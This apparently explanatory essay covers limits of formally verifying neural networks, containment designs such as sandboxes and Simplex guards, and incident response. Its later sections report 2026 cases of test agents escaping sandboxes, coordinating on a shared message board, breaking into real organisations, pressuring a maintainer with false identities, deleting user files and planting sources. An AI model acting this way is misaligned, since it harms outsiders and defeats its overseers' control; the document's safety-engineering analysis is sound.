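For example, no checker can determine, for every program, whether it will ever make a payment. If we added a line that makes a payment to the end of a program that otherwise makes none, the new program would make a payment exactly when the old one finishes. A checker that worked for every program could therefore determine whether any program that makes no payments ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine whether a program finishes for all programs.

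The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs. For example, if a program contains no instruction that could make a payment, it is easy to prove that it never makes one. A checker can also avoid the problem by returning "unknown" when it finds no proof, and the company can then refuse to run the program. Engineers lose little from this if they write programs that are easy to verify, as supporters of provable safety intend.

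The difficulty in Turing's proof does not arise for a single run of a neural network. A network of fixed size always finishes after a fixed number of steps, and on a real computer it has a finite number of possible inputs. Testing them all is possible in principle, but there are too many to test in practice. An agent that runs a network repeatedly, with memory that can grow without limit, is closer to the programs in Turing's proof, but its designers can limit its steps and memory.

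### How engineers verify a neural network

Researchers most often try to prove that a neural network is robust, which means that small changes to the input do not change its answer. More exactly, a network is robust at an input x with radius ε if it gives the same answer for every input whose values each differ from the corresponding value in x by at most ε. For an image, the values are the brightness of each pixel in each colour.

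A very small network is enough to show how a proof works. Its input x is the size of a payment in thousands of dollars, and it calculates how unusual the payment is for a supplier who normally receives 2,000 dollars. Each of its two units applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

a = ReLU(x − 2)

b = ReLU(2 − x)

score = a + b

The company holds back any payment with a score of 1.5 or more. Its engineers want to prove that the network is robust at 2,000 dollars with a radius of 200 dollars, meaning that every payment from 1,800 to 2,200 dollars goes through.

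They can put the whole range through the network at once. If x is between 1.8 and 2.2, then x − 2 is between −0.2 and 0.2, and ReLU turns this into a range from 0 to 0.2 for a. The range for b is the same. The score is therefore between 0 and 0.4, which is below 1.5. This short calculation covers every amount in the range, which testing could do only by trying each one.

The method fails if the engineers increase the radius to 1,000 dollars. Now x is between 1 and 3, so a and b each range from 0 to 1, and the calculation gives a maximum score of 2. But no payment in the range scores more than 1. The calculation handles a and b separately, so it allows for both being 1 at once, but a reaches 1 only for a payment of 3,000 dollars, for which b is 0.

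Engineers can fix this by splitting the problem into two cases. For payments up to 2,000 dollars, a is 0 and b is at most 1. For larger payments, b is 0 and a is at most 1. The score is at most 1 in both cases, which completes the proof.

Splitting always works eventually, because each ReLU either outputs zero or passes its input through unchanged. Once a checker has fixed which case applies to each unit, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But if n units could go either way, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, and for 300 units that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The general problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

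Good tools avoid most splitting by tracking how the units depend on the input. Between x = 1 and x = 3, a is at most (x − 1)/2 and b is at most (3 − x)/2. When the tool adds these limits, x cancels and the sum is exactly 1, which proves the property without any splitting. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, calculates linear limits like these on graphics processors and splits the problem only where the limits are too loose.

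### How large the verified networks are

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes an annual competition between tools for verifying neural networks. A tool earns 10 points when it correctly proves a property or finds a counterexample, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Eleven teams took part in 2026, and α,β-CROWN came first. Eight teams took part the year before, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025).

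One of the test problems uses VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). The properties cover changes ranging from a single pixel to small changes in all 150,528 input values. Most of the other networks are much smaller. Three that recognise traffic signs have between 0.9 and 1.8 million parameters.

The networks most like today's language models are two vision transformers, which apply the same basic design to images. Their designers cut them to two and three layers to make them easier to verify, and also replaced a standard component. The tools have 100 seconds to prove that the network gives an image the same label when every colour value may change by up to 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. A successful proof covers every image within that range, and even if each value can only stay the same or move one step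 up or down, the number of possible images has 1,466 digits.

| Network | Size | Example of a property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Payment network above | 2 ReLU units | Payments from 1,000 to 3,000 dollars go through |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | Small changes to the pixels do not change the sign |
| Vision transformers | 2 or 3 layers | Changes of up to 1/255 do not change the label |
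| VGG-16 | 138 million parameters | Changes to chosen pixels do not change the label |

GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, almost 1,300 times as many as VGG-16. Kimi K2, an open model from 2025, has about a trillion, more than 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. The developers of the leading closed models do not publish their sizes. The number of parameters is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify, because the range of inputs and the kind of network matter too. For example, VGG-16 is easier to verify when only one pixel can change than when all of them can.

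The properties proved are also modest. The two vision transformers label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, and a proof of robustness shows that an answer is stable even though it may be wrong. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that real images change when there is rain or fog, or when people alter the scene. Limits on how far each pixel may change describe these changes poorly. The report adds that formal verification often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because these rarely have a mathematical form.

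Some of the competition's problems are closer to what an engineer would need. Collins Aerospace supplied networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last, and rules requiring the estimate to stay in an expected range when the sensor readings are within certain limits. Other problems concern the stability of a drone and the safe operation of a power grid. These properties are easier to specify because the inputs are physical quantities with known limits and a controller has a single task.

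Even a correct proof of this kind applies to an idealised network. Many of the tools' algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers in ways that depend on the software and hardware. Ladner and colleagues report that this rounding can change counterexamples very close to a boundary from valid to invalid. The organisers now check each counterexample in a fixed software environment, which makes the results repeatable but does not remove the mismatch between exact and rounded arithmetic.

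### Bounds for language models

Nobody can pass a range of inputs through a frontier language model in this way and get a useful result, so some newer methods aim to bound how often a model breaks a rule. They use the fact that a language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for each possible next token.

Suppose the payment agent answers a supplier's email, and the answer must not contain a bank account number. A program can explore the possible answers as a tree, with a branch for each possible next token. It multiplies the probabilities along each path and follows the most likely paths first. Whenever it reaches a finished answer, it adds the answer's probability to one of two totals, one for answers that follow the rule and one for answers that break it. Suppose these totals reach 95% and 0.2%, with 4.8% still unexplored. The chance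 of a violation is then between 0.2%, if all the unexplored answers follow the rule, and 5%, if they all break it.

These limits have no confidence level, unlike test results, because the program calculates the probabilities rather than estimating them from a sample. Such a verifier would be at level 9 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, because the true chance of a violation is never higher than the upper limit it gives.

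The method works best for short answers and for rules that a program can check. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10 billion two-token answers, although a few of them may have most of the probability. For long answers, the probability is spread over so many wordings that the program may cover very little of it. To show that the chance of a violation is below 1 in 100,000, the program must determine whether the rule is kept for answers that make up more than 99.999% of the probability. It can stop following a branch as soon as the rule is broken, because later words cannot remove the account number. But it can rarely be sure that an unfinished answer will keep the rule.

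The bound also applies to only one prompt, so the program must start again if the next email differs by even a word. To cover many prompts, researchers can define a set, draw some at random and calculate a statistical limit for the whole set. The 3/n rule then applies again, and the sample must resemble real use. As before, the guarantee doesn't cover a prompt chosen by a fraudster.

### Proofs and the physical world

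Even a proof about a complete AI model would not establish what happens when the AI acts. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs concern systems of symbols, and that nobody has a formal guarantee about how any engineered system will behave in the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally verified that bugs would not make the landing software fail, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that the computer would not short-circuit. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

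Dickson also argues that the worst threats are the hardest to model. One example of guaranteed safe AI is a system that checks whether a DNA sequence could be used to make something harmful. He argues that predicting precisely what a new virus will do to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, a leading team simulated 20 minutes of a single cell's life, and chose an unusually simple cell to make this possible. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. A speaker in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* also considered proofs about biology far beyond the state of the art. Misinformation may be even harder to model, because a chatbot's developer cannot know where its answer will end up or who will believe it.

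A simulation also needs accurate starting data. In 2024, Google researchers finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Mapping a whole brain at the same level of detail would produce about a million times as much. Dickson accepts that AI will probably help to find proofs, but he sees little evidence that it will soon solve the problems of modelling and measurement. He adds that a customer who talks to a chatbot over the internet can't check that it is the system the proof describes.

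A commenter on the essay accepts some of the criticism of Tegmark and Omohundro, but objects that Dickson attacks a more ambitious version of the other proposals than their supporters put forward. The commenter quotes Dalrymple and colleagues, who list narrower goals, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area. Proving that a synthesiser rejects every sequence on a list does not require simulating a human body.

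Elsewhere in the same paper, Dalrymple and colleagues also propose the ambitious version, a system that would verify that the risk of harmful applications of any given sequence stays below a set limit. Dickson's objections largely apply to that proposal, but they are weaker where a cautious rule can replace an exact prediction. For example, a synthesiser that makes only sequences from an approved list needs no model of what other sequences would do, though it would be of little use to a researcher who works on new ones.

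The narrower goals avoid most of the modelling problem because they concern only what a machine does, not all its consequences. A proof that a synthesiser rejects the listed pathogens would hold no matter which AI sent the order, as long as the real machine matched the one in the proof. It would not protect against a new pathogen that nobody had listed.

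## Containing an AI system that may fail

A company that can neither test its agent enough nor prove it safe can still limit the harm the agent's errors cause. Bloomfield and Rushby consider guaranteed safe AI speculative. They would rely mainly on limiting harm, by trusting the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler guards.

A guard can recognise an error only if somebody has defined what counts as one, and the guard itself may fail. Bloomfield and Rushby compare guards to fire suppression in a building, which makes a fire less dangerous but means engineers also have to consider what happens if the suppression system breaks down.

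### Limits on what an agent can do

The simplest safeguards restrict an agent regardless of why it errs. For the payment agent, the expected yearly loss is N × p × q × L, which came to 36,500 dollars with the invented figures. Containment lowers one or more of N, q and L without changing p, the probability of failure per action.

Narrow permissions mostly lower q, the escape probability. Suppose 60% of the agent's harmful errors are changes to records that it never needs to change. If the company removes the agent's permission to change those records, none of these errors takes effect. q then falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 250 and the expected loss falls to 14,600 dollars, provided the other safeguards and the average loss are the same for all errors. Designers can also limit what an agent can ask for. A medical advice service built on a language model does not need to ask the model how to make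 chemical weapons, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, so its designers can make such requests impossible.

Isolation cuts an agent's connections to whatever it doesn't need to reach. Developers often run agents in a sandbox, a virtual computer from which programs are not supposed to affect other machines. A sandbox lowers L, the average loss, because an agent that deletes every file in it has destroyed only copies. It also lowers q for errors that do harm only outside the sandbox, such as sending a message to the wrong person.

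A cap on each payment lowers L too, but an agent can make many payments below the cap, so the company also needs a limit on the total. If a fault made the agent repeat a mistaken payment of 500 dollars ten times a second, it would pay out 18 million dollars in an hour. A daily limit of 200,000 dollars would stop it after 40 seconds. A limit on the number of actions lowers N only if it cuts into the agent's normal work of 10,000 actions a day. A limit somewhat above that only reduces the damage from a runaway fault.

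Delaying an irreversible action lowers q, but only if somebody uses the time to check for errors. If the company holds every payment for a day and its clerks find half of the errors that got past the other safeguards, the expected loss halves to 18,250 dollars.

A fail-safe shutdown puts a system into a harmless state when something goes wrong. It lowers L by ending a failure sooner, and also lowers q if it takes effect before any harm occurs. But some systems have no harmless state. An aircraft, for example, cannot stop in mid-air. The payment agent can be shut down safely because most companies can go a day without making payments. A driverless car can usually stop, but San Francisco has reported dozens of cases in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency services.

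### A simple backup and a switch

Where stopping is unsafe or too disruptive, engineers can keep a second controller ready to take over. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes as having three parts. A complex controller, which engineers may not have been able to verify fully, normally runs the system. A simple backup controller can keep the system safe, though it may perform worse. A decision module monitors the system and switches to the backup when the complex controller is about to put it in an unsafe state. Lui Sha described such a design in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008) describes the aim as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

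The system has to switch to the backup while the backup can still keep it safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety constraint, and recoverable if the backup can keep the system safe from that state onward. Every recoverable state is admissible, but in some admissible states it is already too late for the backup to keep the system safe.

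Suppose an AI is driving a delivery vehicle towards a wall at 10 metres a second, and the brakes can reduce its speed by 5 metres a second every second. To stop, the vehicle needs

10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres.

At 8 metres from the wall, the vehicle hasn't hit anything, so its state is admissible. But the state is not recoverable, and switching to the backup would only make the crash less severe.

If the decision module checks only every tenth of a second, it must switch to the backup before the distance left falls to the 10 metres the vehicle needs to stop. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 10 metres a second and can accelerate by at most 2 metres per second squared. Before the next check, it could travel 1.01 metres and reach 10.2 metres a second, and it would then need another 10.4 metres to stop. The module must therefore switch when about 11.4 metres remain. Engineers can calculate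 this from the vehicle's position, speed and physical limits without knowing how the AI chooses its actions.

Engineers need to know what the backup can achieve. On a wet road the brakes may need 15 metres, so a module that switches at 11.4 metres would switch too late. Engineers can add a larger margin, but the backup will then interrupt more safe driving. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) says that, in Simplex generally, the switching rule depends on how engineers describe the states from which the backup can recover.

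Engineers don't always have to verify the backup controller in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replaced this requirement with checks made while the system runs. In one of their case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding, even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

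For the payment agent, the backup can be as simple as holding a payment. A mistaken payment is recoverable until the bank sends the money, so a guard that reviews each day's payments after they have gone out is too late, however accurate it is. Delaying payments by a day extends the period in which mistakes are recoverable.

The original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that a fault in the operating system can crash the backup or the decision module, leaving the system unprotected. If the complex controller runs on the same operating system, one fault may disable both the controller and its safeguard.

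### What a second guard adds

A company that doesn't trust one guard can add another. If each of two guards misses 1% of failures, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same failure 1 time in 10,000. But the guards may miss a failure for a shared reason, such as relying on the same faulty database. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault or event defeats several safeguards at once.

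Let m be the share of failures that each guard misses and β the share of those misses that come from a common cause. Then, approximately,

q = βm + ((1 − β)m)².

The first term covers failures that both guards miss for the shared reason, and the second covers failures they miss separately. If m is 1% and β is 10%, q is 0.001 + 0.009², or about 1 in 930. For the payment agent, the expected loss would be about $3,900 a year, compared with $365 if the misses were independent.

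| Number of guards, each missing 1% | Failures that escape if misses are independent | Failures that escape if a tenth of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 930 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 1,000 |

Guards beyond the second barely reduce q, because the common cause defeats them all. Halving β with only two guards would reduce q to about 1 in 1,700, which is lower than any number of extra guards could achieve while β stays at a tenth.

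β is very hard to measure. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, it is infeasible to validate that two safeguards fail independently, although engineers can gain modest confidence in this independence and look for evidence against it. Some situations are hard for any system to interpret. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an accident in San Francisco in which a human driver struck a pedestrian, who landed under a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi then dragged the pedestrian several yards. They doubt that any test set would have included this situation, so several differently built perception systems might all have failed.

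*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) found that 27 separately written versions of one program did not fail independently. The program had to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and the tests differed between versions so that they would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th version, which had already been through several million tests.

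Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. Yet at least two programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs, and eight failed on two of those inputs. According to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), more than one program would have failed on only about 127 inputs if failures had been independent. One program from Irvine failed on 936 inputs, including all 323 on which one program from Virginia failed. If their failures had been independent, the two would have been expected to fail together less than once. Failures were much less closely linked in most pairs from different universities, but a β of a tenth would have been far too low for this pair.

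The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson concluded that writing several versions may improve reliability less than predicted by a calculation that assumes the versions fail independently. They did not conclude that the method is useless, and they warned that the result might not extend to other programs.

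Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Agents from five suppliers wrote 69 programs from the same specification, divided equally between Pascal, Rust and Python, and 21 of them failed the acceptance test. *Reliability via N-version programming* reports that two or more of the Pascal programs failed together on 426 inputs, compared with the 6 expected if failures were independent. For Rust, they failed together on 424 inputs, compared with 6 expected, and for Python on 424, compared with 57. The observed totals are nearly the same for all three languages, so many of the programs probably contained the same mistake whatever the language. Combining versions still improved reliability on average.

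These results suggest that a guard built on one AI model will miss some of the same errors as an agent built on another, even if the models come from different companies. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that ordinary redundancy remains vulnerable to these correlated faults in learned components, and recommends combining different kinds of algorithm or sensor. A short program that checks account numbers is less likely than a second AI model to repeat the first model's misunderstanding of an invoice, although the program and the first model could still rely on the same incorrect supplier record.

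### Breaches during tests in July 2026

In July 2026, three organisations discovered that AI agents in their cybersecurity tests had acted against real targets. All three had removed some of the models' usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, so they depended heavily on containment.

OpenAI's agents were trying to solve difficult hacking exercises in separate sandboxes without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they got around this isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for ways to cheat on the exercises. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI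 found no effect on its customers' data.

The sandboxes shared a service for installing software, which had access to the internet. Agents found previously unknown flaws in this service and also used it to leave messages for each other. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used this message board over a week, and that 700 joined the attack. The shared service gave the sandboxes a common weakness, so they did not act as separate barriers. Once a few agents had found the weakness, others could learn of it from the messages.

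OpenAI also names causes unrelated to the sandbox. It had not applied the safeguards of its public products to these tests. It later found that the standard ChatGPT instructions and surrounding software could reduce the rate at which a model tried to compromise infrastructure in the same exercises by more than a hundredfold. It also had not run the monitors that read the models' reasoning, which it estimates would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. Some tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that models were breaking out of their test environments.

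The news led Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the test environment had left the connection open, so there was no barrier to get past.

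In four of the runs, a model took credentials from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to go further into the company's infrastructure. In the last run, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real, whereas an older model had carried on after recognising that its target was real. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

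Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but that rate doesn't estimate how often Claude would do harm in ordinary work, because the exercises told the model to attack something. Anthropic also says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what these models did. The more general lesson is that an estimate of q can be very wrong. Anthropic believed isolation would stop any attack on outsiders, but in these runs it could stop none. The company says that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests, and monitoring during them, could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

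The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately gave seven models internet access during an exercise so that they could download tools. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran the exercise 122 times, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

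In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, and the agents did not break out of AISI's sandboxes. Scientific American reports that AISI called the case its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

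AISI gives several causes. A mistake in some instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve by the intended route, although agents also misbehaved in some runs without this mistake. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI relied on general security monitoring, which alerted staff only after the fact, and had not reconsidered open internet access soon enough as models improved. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but some of the activity had begun three days earlier. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people's vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

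These incidents show that containment can fail badly, but they are weak evidence against containment done well. Anthropic's tests lacked the isolation that everyone thought they had, and AISI had chosen to do without it. OpenAI's breach is more troubling because the company had tested its sandbox and the agents still found a way out. OpenAI has since paused some of its training and added controls meant to prevent a compromised sandbox or supporting service from opening a path to the internet by itself.

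### How well anyone can know a guard's reliability

A sceptic could say that containment only replaces one unknown number, p, with another, q. The company no longer has to know p so precisely, but it has to know q, and in July even specialists were wrong about their own q.

The 3/n rule also applies to guards. To claim with 95% confidence that a guard misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful actions, testers must see it block all 3,000 harmful actions in a test. The agent's 30,000 test actions without a failure put its failure rate p below 1 in 10,000. Together, the two results suggest that fewer than 1 action in 10 million leads to a failure that escapes the guard, with at least 90% confidence that both limits hold. The company would need 30 million test actions to support that figure by testing the agent and guard as a single system.

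How much this reduces testing depends on where the 3,000 harmful actions come from. An agent with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 would need about 30 million actions to produce that many, so waiting for real errors would not reduce testing at all. Testers therefore have to invent the errors. The guard's record then applies only to errors like the invented ones, and the agent may fail in ways that nobody imagined.

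Supporters of containment can reply that a guard may be far simpler than the system it guards. A program that compares each account number with an approved list might be a few dozen lines long. Engineers can read all of it and may be able to prove it correct. It also makes the same comparison whether the agent misread an invoice, was tricked or was trying to steal. An invented error therefore tests the program as well as a real one, which removes most of the difficulty of testing it.

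That reply is convincing for a guard with a simple rule, but such a rule misses a lot. The approved list doesn't stop an agent from paying a genuine supplier ten times too much. The program also needs a computer to run on and a list that nobody has tampered with, and these may be far more complicated than the program. OpenAI's sandboxes had a simple purpose but depended on a package service complex enough to contain flaws nobody knew about.

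### Guards that need AI to perceive

A guard is harder to keep simple when it has to understand its surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish guards that engineers can assure without any AI from guards that themselves depend on AI. An uncrewed aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a block of airspace can use the first kind. An ordinary navigation system can locate the aircraft, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back at the boundary, whatever the AI does.

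A self-driving car has no such boundary. A guard can use well-understood physics to check whether a planned manoeuvre would hit anything, but it first needs data about what is on the road, which normally comes from machine learning. If it uses the same data as the AI it checks, it will miss any pedestrian the AI misses. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking with a bicycle. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification, from vehicle to "other" to bicycle to unknown, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same software would have had the same faulty information.

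Engineers can instead give the guard its own simple sensors, as in automatic emergency braking. This avoids most of the dependence on AI but protects against fewer dangers. Tests by the American Automobile Association found current braking systems somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but ineffective against sideways collisions at intersections. Simple guards also raise false alarms. For example, the car's AI may correctly recognise an object as an empty cardboard box and prepare to drive over it, while the guard detects only an obstacle and brakes hard.

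Bloomfield and Rushby compromise by putting an AI-based guard between the main AI and the simple backup. This guard might also classify the box as an unknown obstacle, but from further away, in time to change lanes. Nobody has to prove the guard is highly reliable, because its job is to make emergency braking rare enough for passengers to tolerate. The safety claim still depends on the simple backup, so the guard does not help with dangers that the backup cannot detect.

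Designers can sometimes change the task so that a simple guard is enough. An automated shuttle bus that runs on a closed track needs much less perception than one that shares a road with cyclists. The payment company could stop accepting invoices as free-form letters and require suppliers to enter the order number, amount and account in fixed fields. An ordinary program could then compare each field with the company's records without interpreting any text. It would still approve a bill for goods that never arrived, unless the warehouse recorded deliveries and the program checked those records too.

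## Limiting the damage after a failure

Some of the payment agent's harmful errors will get past even good safeguards. The cost depends on how quickly people notice an error, stop it and repair the damage, and on whether anyone compensates the victims. In the formula N × p × q × L, detecting, stopping and repairing errors lowers L, the average loss from a failure that gets past the safeguards.

### How delay adds to the loss

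A simple model divides the loss from one escaped failure into a part that grows with time and a part that nobody can repair:

loss = r × (time to detect + time to stop) + U.

Here r is the harm per hour while the failure continues, with repairable harm counted at the cost of repairing it. U is the harm that people cannot repair afterwards.

Suppose a faulty update makes the agent confuse some suppliers with others. Each day it sends 100 payments of $240 to the wrong suppliers, a total of $24,000 a day or $1,000 an hour. The guard lets them through because the company has paid these accounts before and the daily total is well below the $200,000 limit. Correcting the mistakes costs $500 for each hour the fault lasts, so r is 500. Once staff notice the fault, they need an hour to stop the agent. The company recovers 90% of the money if it asks promptly, but only half if it asks after a month.

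| | Detection after an hour | Detection after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the agent stops | 2 hours | 721 hours |
| Cost of correcting the mistakes | $1,000 | $360,500 |
| Money sent to the wrong suppliers | $2,000 | $721,000 |
| Money never recovered (U) | $200 | $360,500 |
| Total loss | $1,200 | $721,000 |

The fault lasts about 360 times as long in the second case, but the loss is 600 times as large, because delay also makes the money harder to recover.

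The model is also useful for deciding what to speed up. If staff took an hour to notice the fault, an automatic switch that stopped the agent in a minute would nearly halve the loss. If they took a month, the switch would reduce a loss of 721,000 dollars by only about 1,000 dollars.

Faster detection costs money too. If clerks check ten of the agent's 10,000 daily actions at random, they will find one of the 100 wrong payments after ten days on average. To cut that to an hour, they would have to check 2,400 actions a day. A program that compares each payment with the supplier named on the invoice would be cheaper, but it would find only this kind of mistake.

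Assuming a constant rate underestimates harm that spreads. If a malicious program doubles the number of computers it has infected every hour, one infected computer becomes 1,024 after ten hours, and each further hour of delay adds as much harm as all the hours before it.

Slow detection can also make restoration impossible. A company that keeps its backups for two weeks can undo a bad change it notices within that time. If it notices after a month, every backup it still has contains the error. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) describes a model that deleted users' files and entire working databases without their consent. Users with separate copies could recover their data, but the others might have lost theirs permanently.

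The records that investigators need may disappear as well. After an ordinary software fault in February 2026, OpenAI lost some of its customers' audit logs, which record who did what in an account. Its database supplier had no detailed history of changes, and OpenAI could restore only part of the missing data from other sources.

### The Medicare portal breach

An incident in Australia shows how long each step can take. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI was testing an agent internally by having it research public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament in November. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, the agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible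 for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or kept any access.

| Stage | Dates in Australia | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has not noticed the breach | 19 June to 12 August | at most 54 days |
| OpenAI has noticed but not told the government | 12 August to 10 September | at least 29 days |
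| OpenAI has sent an email, but the portal is still online | 10 to 15 September | 5 days 15 hours |

OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of earlier agent runs. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay that followed to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI then emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email, and that the public learned of it on 24 September.

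Services Australia did not notice the breach on its own. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email. He also said OpenAI had learned that it was better to inform people early, even with partial information. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents and was spending over 500,000 dollars a day searching its records for more.

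The delay probably did not increase the harm this agent did, because its access seems to have been brief. But for 88 days, anyone else could have used the flaw in the portal. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected flaw and now take about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If so, even the last and shortest stage in the table lasted more than ten times as long as attackers now need.

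A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the 88-day delay. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, a company has five days after becoming aware of a serious cybersecurity breach to report it, and fifteen days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment (The Next Web, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). If the breach counted as serious, the five-day limit could have removed at least 24 days, but it would not have shortened the time before OpenAI noticed.

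Other incidents also took a while to find. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports a delay of ten days for a model that used somebody else's access key and 22 days for one that inserted unrelated instructions into its own working notes. A third model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite it as a source. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates such an upload to October 2025. This appears to be an upload that, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI discovered about seven months later, on 25 May 2026.

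In response to the Medicare breach, the Australian government ordered departments in September to review the security of outdated computer systems, as CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but has not published the full report. It also plans an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

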